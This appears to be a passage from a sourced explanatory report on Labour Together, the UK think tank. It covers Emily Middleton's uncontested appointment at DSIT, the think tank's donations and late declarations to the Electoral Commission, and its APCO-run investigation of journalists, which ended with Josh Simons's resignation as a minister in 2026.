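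The competition between the two think tanks was also not clear-cut. Shortly before she left TBI, Innes wrote a paper with Kakkad and another colleague, Ryan Wain, that called for a digital "wallet" to hold the personal data that different parts of government keep on each citizen. Two years later she co-wrote *BritCard*, Labour Together's digital identity proposal. *BritCard* made a different argument, about border control, but if Labour's interest in digital identity came through Labour Together, it can also be traced back to TBI.

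### Emily Middleton's appointment

Middleton's route from the think tank into government is the best documented, and it shows how hard it is to credit any one organisation. She was a policy fellow at Labour Together, and her secondment to Labour began two months after the think tank published "AI-pocalypse? No." Kyle did not name the secondee from Public Digital in his declaration, but the dates and subject match Middleton's secondment almost exactly. The paper may have helped her to get noticed, but the released documents do not establish this.

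After the July 2024 election, Kyle led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the government's central digital teams that month.

- 4 July 2024: Middleton's secondment to Labour ended, and she returned to Public Digital.
- 11 July: DSIT shared her CV with the Public Appointments Commissioner. It still gave the dates of her Labour role as "January 2024 – present".
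- 15 July: Kyle and Mike Potter, the government's chief digital officer, discussed her as "an excellent addition to the department".
- 22 July: DSIT's chief operating officer told Kyle that she had started as director general for digital centre design.

The last two entries come from *Annex C* (2024), a set of extracts from emails that DSIT released under freedom of information law. A director general is one rank below the permanent secretary who runs a department. Middleton's first task was a 12-week project to work out the scope, strategy and structure of a new digital centre of government.

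By law, the civil service normally appoints people on merit after a fair and open competition. DSIT held no competition for this post, and the person who asked for Middleton's CV cited "the controversy about her appointment". One objection is that civil servants have to serve ministers of any party impartially, and Middleton took a very senior post 18 days after she stopped working for one party. Another is that her employer, Public Digital, which sells advice on digital government, had given Kyle £66,560 worth of her time while he was in opposition, assuming she was the secondee. Kyle plainly favoured the appointment. According to the summary of his meeting with Potter, he was also "keen to support bringing in top talent where his personal impact would help".

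Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, defended the department in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* (2025). He said the need was immediate, the role required specialist skills, and it arose from the reorganisation of departments after the election. DSIT had made this case to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, and obtained agreement to use an exception to the normal rules.

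The defence is convincing on skills. Besides her international work at Public Digital, Middleton had led the design of the London Office of Technology and Innovation. Urgency is also a reasonable ground for staffing a 12-week project quickly, but it is a less persuasive explanation for her staying on afterwards. Her official biography, *Emily Middleton*, gives her present post as interim director general for digital transformation, whose responsibilities include digital strategy and the public sector's adoption of AI. Narayan did not address the gift of staff time, although he was asked only about the business need. An open competition might well have produced the same appointment, and it would have spared her and the department most of the suspicion.

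### The manifesto, the blueprint and the four questions

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 touched on some of the four subjects that Middleton and Innes had raised in 2023: digital teams, trust over data, skills and regional benefits. It promised a National Data Library, to support research and public services with safeguards on how the data was used, and a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators keep up with new technology. The previous autumn, Innes had argued for more agile regulators. But the manifesto also promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, which was Kyle's policy rather than Labour Together's.

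In January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025), which launched the digital centre under the old name of the Government Digital Service. The blueprint has six priorities: joining up services, using AI for the public good, building shared digital and data systems, strengthening leadership and talent, changing how government funds and buys technology, and being more open about performance.

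The blueprint answers the question about skilled teams by far the most fully. It blames poor pay, leaders with little reason to care about digital services, and digital chiefs who lack the power to shape strategy. It proposes putting digital leadership at the centre of decisions. On trust, it promises to publish more performance data and do more work in the open. That would help people judge whether a service works, which is different from knowing who has looked at their records. Its skills plans are mainly for public servants. For everyone else, it offers support for people who struggle to get online. None of the six priorities is about spreading the gains from technology to poorer towns and regions.

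One passage in the blueprint is very close to the 2023 paper, in which Middleton and Innes argued that departments fail to build common systems partly because one of them pays while others save the money. The blueprint makes the same point about organisations that count only the value they create for themselves. As a result, it says, families whose child qualifies for free school meals may have to apply to as many as 15 services, and people use more than 44 different accounts to deal with government. "Tell Us Once" was meant to fix this kind of problem.

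Middleton is the obvious link, since she co-wrote the paper and then worked on the design of the digital centre. But the resemblance does not prove that Labour Together shaped the blueprint. People who work on digital government had been making these complaints for years, and Middleton could have brought them from Public Digital even if she had never been a policy fellow. The blueprint also drew on a review that involved more than 100 public bodies, and Kyle thanked an outside advisory panel. A draft, minute or email showing that someone had put a Labour Together proposal into the blueprint would be stronger evidence. The extracts that DSIT released about Middleton do not mention the think tank.

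### Innes and Simons join the government

Innes moved to DSIT in autumn 2025, about three months after publishing *BritCard*. She became a special adviser to Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle that September. Special advisers are openly political appointees and are exempt from the civil service's impartiality rules, so her move was less of a constitutional problem than Middleton's.

Simons took longer to get a post in technology, the subject he knew best. He spent a year as a backbencher and ministerial aide, in posts that covered the environment and then justice, before becoming a junior Cabinet Office minister in September 2025. On 9 January 2026 Starmer gave him a second post, at DSIT, as minister for digital identity. He was responsible for designing digital ID and delivering it across government, and for data and digital public services. This put him in charge of much of what Middleton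 and Innes had written about in 2023, in the department where Middleton was a director general. He held the job for seven weeks before resigning over Labour Together's investigation of journalists.

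## Donations and the investigation of journalists

Labour Together depended on a few rich donors. According to Eaton, it received £1.74 million in the year to late March 2024, up from £165,000 the year before. He said the main donors included Gary Lubner, a former head of the windscreen repairer Autoglass, and Trevor Chinn, a philanthropist and Jewish community leader.

The biggest donor seems to have been Martin Taylor, who had founded a hedge fund. Spartacus Educational's *Labour Together*, an account hostile to the group, reproduces totals compiled by the investigative journalist Paul Holden. He put the group's income between 2023 and July 2024 at £3.92 million, including £2.1 million from Taylor. If Holden and Eaton are both right, at least £2 million arrived between late March and July 2024, around the time of the election.

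Labour Together passed much of the money on to the party. It gave £1.45 million to Labour ahead of the election, and £280,000 to 23 MPs, according to Geoghegan and Sharife in *Wife of Starmer's comms chief had direct knowledge of Labour Together's investigation*. Labour's list of donors would show Labour Together's name, but readers would also need Labour Together's declarations to find out whose money it was.

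Simons told Eaton that he felt "fairly uncompromising" about fundraising. He thought the left was sometimes averse to talking to people with money, and said many of the donors he had met knew they were lucky and wanted to help the country. Even if that is true, an organisation that gets more than half its income from one donor has a reason to keep him happy. Simons's promise to declare donations openly was a better defence, but Labour Together had a bad record of declaring them.

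### The late declarations and the fine

Labour Together has to report donations to the Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance, within 30 days of accepting them. Between 2017 and 2020, mostly under McSweeney, it repeatedly failed to do so. Wright (2026) lists the breaches in *Labour Together*, a written answer to Parliament on the Commission's behalf. The group delivered 27 donation reports late, covering £739,492. The delays ranged from 39 days to 1,292 days, or about three and a half years. The group also recorded a £20,000 cash donation as £18,000 and missed the deadline for appointing a person responsible for its reporting.

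The Commission fined Labour Together £14,250, about 2% of the sum reported late, in September 2021, a year before Simons took over. The question that Wright answered gives that date, and Business Insider published *Labour group with links to Keir Starmer fined £14,250* (2021) on 21 September. Eaton, writing in May 2024, mistakenly dated the fine to 2023.

Labour Together blamed "human error", and Simons told Eaton that it had learned from the episode. On 12 November 2023 the Sunday Times published a more damaging explanation. Its reporters Gabriel Pogrund and Harry Yorke, who had worked with Holden, accused McSweeney of deliberately keeping the donors secret. Sharife and Geoghegan write in *McSweeney's think tank paid PR firm to investigate journalists* that the alleged aim was to make a well-funded plan to take over the party look like a humble grassroots initiative. The Commission's list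 of breaches is not enough to establish which explanation is correct, because Labour Together would have filed late in either case.

Simons was not responsible for any of this. But the story came out as a general election was approaching, and Holden, who was writing a book on the same subject, had somehow obtained confidential material.

### What Labour Together hired APCO to do

That month Labour Together hired APCO Worldwide, an American public affairs firm. Sharife and Geoghegan put the price at £30,000 or more. *Keir Starmer Allies Funded Smear Campaign Against Journalists* (Carroll, 2026) gives £36,000, citing the Sunday Times. The two figures would match if the higher one includes 20% VAT.

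Geoghegan and Sharife have seen the contract. It committed APCO to investigate "the sourcing, funding and origins" of the Sunday Times article, along with forthcoming work by Holden and the American journalist Matt Taibbi. The resulting evidence was to be used in the media to "create narratives that would proactively undermine any future attacks on Labour Together". The passages they quote do not mention a hack.

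Kate Forrester, who ran APCO's London office, had joined Labour Together's advisory board a month earlier and was married to Paul Ovenden, then Starmer's head of communications. She told Geoghegan and Sharife that she knew about the work and received some of the briefings, but that her involvement was "peripheral" and that she never attended a board meeting.

Tom Harper, a former Sunday Times journalist, led the project. In a December 2023 memo, APCO suggested that the newspaper's information might have been leaked by someone at the Electoral Commission or Labour Together, or might have come from a hack of the Commission. The hack was real and publicly known, but Sharife and Geoghegan say APCO offered no evidence connecting it to the story.

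A longer briefing, dated 29 December, concerned Shadow World Investigations, the outlet Holden ran with Andrew Feinstein. It argued that Holden's work blurred journalism, activism and campaigning, and called his organisation's funding from George Soros's foundations a "significant leverage point". It also highlighted Feinstein's support for Jeremy Corbyn and his appearances on Russia Today. APCO's papers named Pogrund, Yorke, Henry Dyer of the Guardian and others as "significant persons of interest".

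The fullest version of the report ran to 58 pages. According to The New World, which summarised the Sunday Times's account of February 2026, the report was nicknamed "Operation Cannon" and almost ten pages contained "deeply personal and false claims" about Pogrund. It also falsely suggested that the Sunday Times journalists might be part of a Russian conspiracy or have used emails hacked by the Kremlin. The BBC reported that the personal material covered Pogrund's faith, relationships and upbringing, according to The Week's *Labour Together's 'smear campaign' against journalists*. His upbringing has no bearing on whether a donation was declared on time and is very unlikely to help trace a hack.

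### Who saw it, and the approach to the security agency

In January 2024 Simons emailed McSweeney and Ovenden at their Labour Party addresses to propose a meeting with Harper. He told them Harper would be "delivering his report on Paul Holden on Monday". Geoghegan and Sharife published the email in May 2026 in *Starmer's inner circle knew about APCO's Labour Together investigation*, after Holden used data protection law to get documents from Labour Together.

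Labour figures said that the meeting took place and the material presented was heavily redacted. They said McSweeney and Ovenden knew about the report and approved of it, but had not commissioned it or helped to write it, and that Starmer did not know it existed. The Sunday Times reported that members of the shadow cabinet also saw the report. Labour has always said that Labour Together was a separate legal entity and that the party had no part in commissioning the work. The email is consistent with this, but it shows that Simons was keeping two of Starmer's most senior aides informed.

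Harper then advised Simons to report a suspected hack to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that deals with cyber attacks. He suggested stressing that a hostile state might be trying to interfere in British politics before an election, which he wrote "should focus their minds".

Simons told the NCSC he believed that a hack of the Electoral Commission had exposed sensitive personal information. He also described Holden as part of a "far-left network" that spread pro-Russian propaganda, and called the coverage a co-ordinated effort to discredit Starmer and Labour. Drawing on the Guardian's reporting, Tomlinson (2026) wrote in *Labour minister 'falsely linked journalists to pro-Kremlin' network in 'McCarthyite smear' campaign* that Simons was accused of personally naming journalists to British intelligence officials. The NCSC declined to investigate,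 according to Middle East Eye's *Labour Together*. Simons says the agency met Labour Together and thanked it for filing the case, which is compatible with a decision not to investigate.

Simons forwarded the complaint to a Guardian journalist, according to emails that Geoghegan and Sharife published. They understand that the recipient was not Pippa Crerar, the paper's political editor. Crerar wrote to Holden on 8 February 2024. According to his account in The Nerve, she told him that the Guardian planned to report the next day that the NCSC was investigating whether someone had used hacked information to target Labour. Holden feared that the article would badly damage or destroy his reputation. He replied that he could prove he had not received hacked material and would sue if the paper hinted otherwise, and the Guardian did not publish the article.

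An official complaint is useful to anyone who wants to discredit a reporter, because a newspaper can report that the authorities are looking into it without having to show that the accusation is true. The contract had asked for something close to this. This does not prove that Simons disbelieved his own complaint, but he was passing it to the press when nobody had established that Labour Together's material had been hacked.

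The hack theory is now much weaker. Labour Together brought in cybersecurity experts in 2026, and the resulting report found "reasonable evidence" that a source had leaked the material and that nobody had hacked it at Labour Together. Simons did not have that finding in early 2024, but he had APCO's memo, which listed a leak as one of its two explanations.

### What Simons, APCO and the journalists say

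Sharife and Geoghegan broke the story in early February 2026, when Simons was a minister. He called the claim that he had asked APCO to investigate journalists "nonsense" and said he had hired the firm to look into a "suspected illegal hack" (Nation.Cymru, *Labour-linked think tank accused of paying firm to investigate journalists*, 2026).

APCO described the job differently, telling Politico that Labour Together had retained it to research "a news article and upcoming published works" and so inform its communication strategy. Geoghegan and Sharife point out that this explanation did not mention a hack. Mace Magazine's *Labour-linked PA firm to be probed by Cabinet Office* reports that, after the criticism grew, APCO said it took any suggestion that it had breached its own standards very seriously and was carrying out a detailed internal review.

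Simons gave his fullest account when he resigned, in *Letter from Josh Simons MP to Prime Minister* (Simons, 2026). He wrote that he had never sought to smear the newspaper reporters and had not known until a few weeks earlier that APCO had labelled Yorke and Dyer persons of interest. He said he had neither expected nor welcomed the "reprehensible material" about Pogrund and had removed it at once, and he called what happened to Pogrund "a disgrace".

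Simons was much less apologetic about Holden. He feared that Holden's book would be used to play down antisemitism in the party under Corbyn, and he thought the published book justified that fear. He objected to its quotation marks around "antisemitism crisis" and its endorsement from Feinstein. "As a Jewish Labour MP, I make no apologies for that vigilance," he wrote. Given his time in Corbyn's office, there is little reason to doubt that he felt strongly about this. A wish to challenge the book's argument is a reason to write a reply, but it is not evidence of a hack and does not explain why Labour Together needed to know how the Sunday Times had sourced a story about donations.

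Holden believes that Labour Together, APCO and the top of the Labour Party ran "in effect, a joint project" against him, which also intruded on his family and colleagues. The January email supports part of this, since McSweeney and Ovenden knew about the work and, according to Labour's own people, approved it. The published documents do not show that either of them directed it.

The contract is the hardest evidence for Simons to explain. He says he did not intend APCO to scrutinise newspaper journalists, but it is difficult to investigate a newspaper article's sourcing without looking at the people who wrote it. His claim that APCO went too far is better supported, because the published wording includes no request for details of a reporter's faith or relationships.

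### The Independent Adviser and the resignation

On 15 February 2026 Starmer asked officials to establish the facts. When MPs raised the matter in the Commons on 23 February, Darren Jones answered for the government. Labour Together had helped to staff his office when Labour was in opposition. Starmer then referred Simons to Sir Laurie Magnus, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who advises the prime minister on whether ministers have followed the Ministerial Code.

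Magnus (2026) wrote in his *Letter from the Independent Adviser to the Prime Minister*, dated 27 February, that he saw "no basis for advising you of any breach of the Ministerial Code". He was satisfied that Simons had made his statements in good faith. But he told Starmer to consider whether he still had confidence in Simons, given the distraction and the possible damage to the government's reputation.

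This cleared Simons of less than it might seem, because the Code generally covers what ministers do in office. Magnus mainly judged whether Simons had been honest about the affair in 2026. He did not rule on whether Labour Together should have commissioned the work in 2023, and he drew no conclusions about APCO. Simons conceded to him that the terms agreed with APCO were wider than he had understood, and that he had been too hasty in appointing the firm without legal advice. In his resignation letter the next day, Simons wrote that he had "hired expert lawyers" as part of his response to the disclosure. Both statements can be true if the lawyers advised on the suspected hack and did not review APCO's terms.

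Simons resigned on 28 February, saying he had become a distraction from the government's work. Starmer accepted his resignation and noted that Magnus had found no breach.

The affair continued after he left. The Public Relations and Communications Association, APCO's trade body, had already opened an investigation into the firm's work. Labour's general secretary, Hollie Ridley, had refused the Labour MP John McDonnell's request for a party inquiry, saying that the party neither controlled Labour Together nor counted it as an affiliate. In May, the Commons Speaker told McDonnell that his concerns needed "to be investigated thoroughly".

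That month Democracy for Sale's *Labour Together PR firm tried to destroy crucial evidence* alleged that Harper had told a freelance contractor to destroy material about the project after the story broke, although APCO's lawyers had ordered staff to preserve it. The contractor reported this to the Serious Fraud Office, and APCO began arbitration against the contractor. Such a report does not mean that the office has opened a case. Harper has since left APCO.

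Alison Phillips, a former journalist who now runs Labour Together (renamed ThinkLabour), called APCO's work "indefensible" and said nobody should have commissioned it. Also in May, an MP asked the Cabinet Office to place the papers from its fact-finding exercise in the parliamentary library (UK Parliament, 2026). Those papers might show what Simons knew about the contract when he approved it.
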